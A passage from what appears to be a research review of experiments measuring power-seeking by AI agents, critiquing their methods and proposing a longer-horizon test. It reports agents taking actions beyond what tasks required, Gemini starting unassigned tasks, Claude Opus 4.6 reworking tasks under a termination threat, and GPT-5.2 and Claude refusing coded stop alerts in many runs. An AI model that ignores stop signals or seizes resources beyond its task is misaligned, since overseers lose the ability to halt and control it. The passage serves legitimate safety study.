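After corrections for the judge's mistakes, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's cases to confusion, because it often started later tasks before anyone had assigned them. A threat to terminate agents that passed too few tests didn't increase power-seeking overall, but it did affect Claude Opus 4.6, which often went back to repair earlier tasks when its pass rate was below the required 70%. It said openly that it did this to meet the requirement.

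Some agents also refused to stop. During the runs, Azarm and colleagues sent the agent a security alert, marked with an agreed code, that told it to abandon its task. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts as attempts to trick it. They counted these refusals separately from power-seeking. An agent that mistrusts an alert isn't necessarily trying to survive, but people still have the same problem stopping it.

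Neither study tests goal-robust power very well. Azarm and colleagues count actions "beyond what is necessary", which could include small precautions, the digital equivalent of carrying taxi money. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) similarly uses a judge that looks for intermediate goals nobody explicitly requested, but people rarely request every sensible precaution. A low score could therefore mean that an agent respected other people's resources, or that it didn't prepare for trouble at all.

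The tasks also gave the agents little reason to prepare for a distant future. They were short, and in the study by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, agents completed 98.9% of the tasks in which the official route was open. In *SysAdmin*, the judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Harder tasks may therefore bring out more of this behaviour, although Gemini's confusion could explain part of the difference. A better test would give agents a goal that takes weeks, make breakdowns likely, and let them either rent spare capacity or take it from others. Researchers could count reserves and seizures separately, and see whether agents that become better at preparing for trouble also take more from others.
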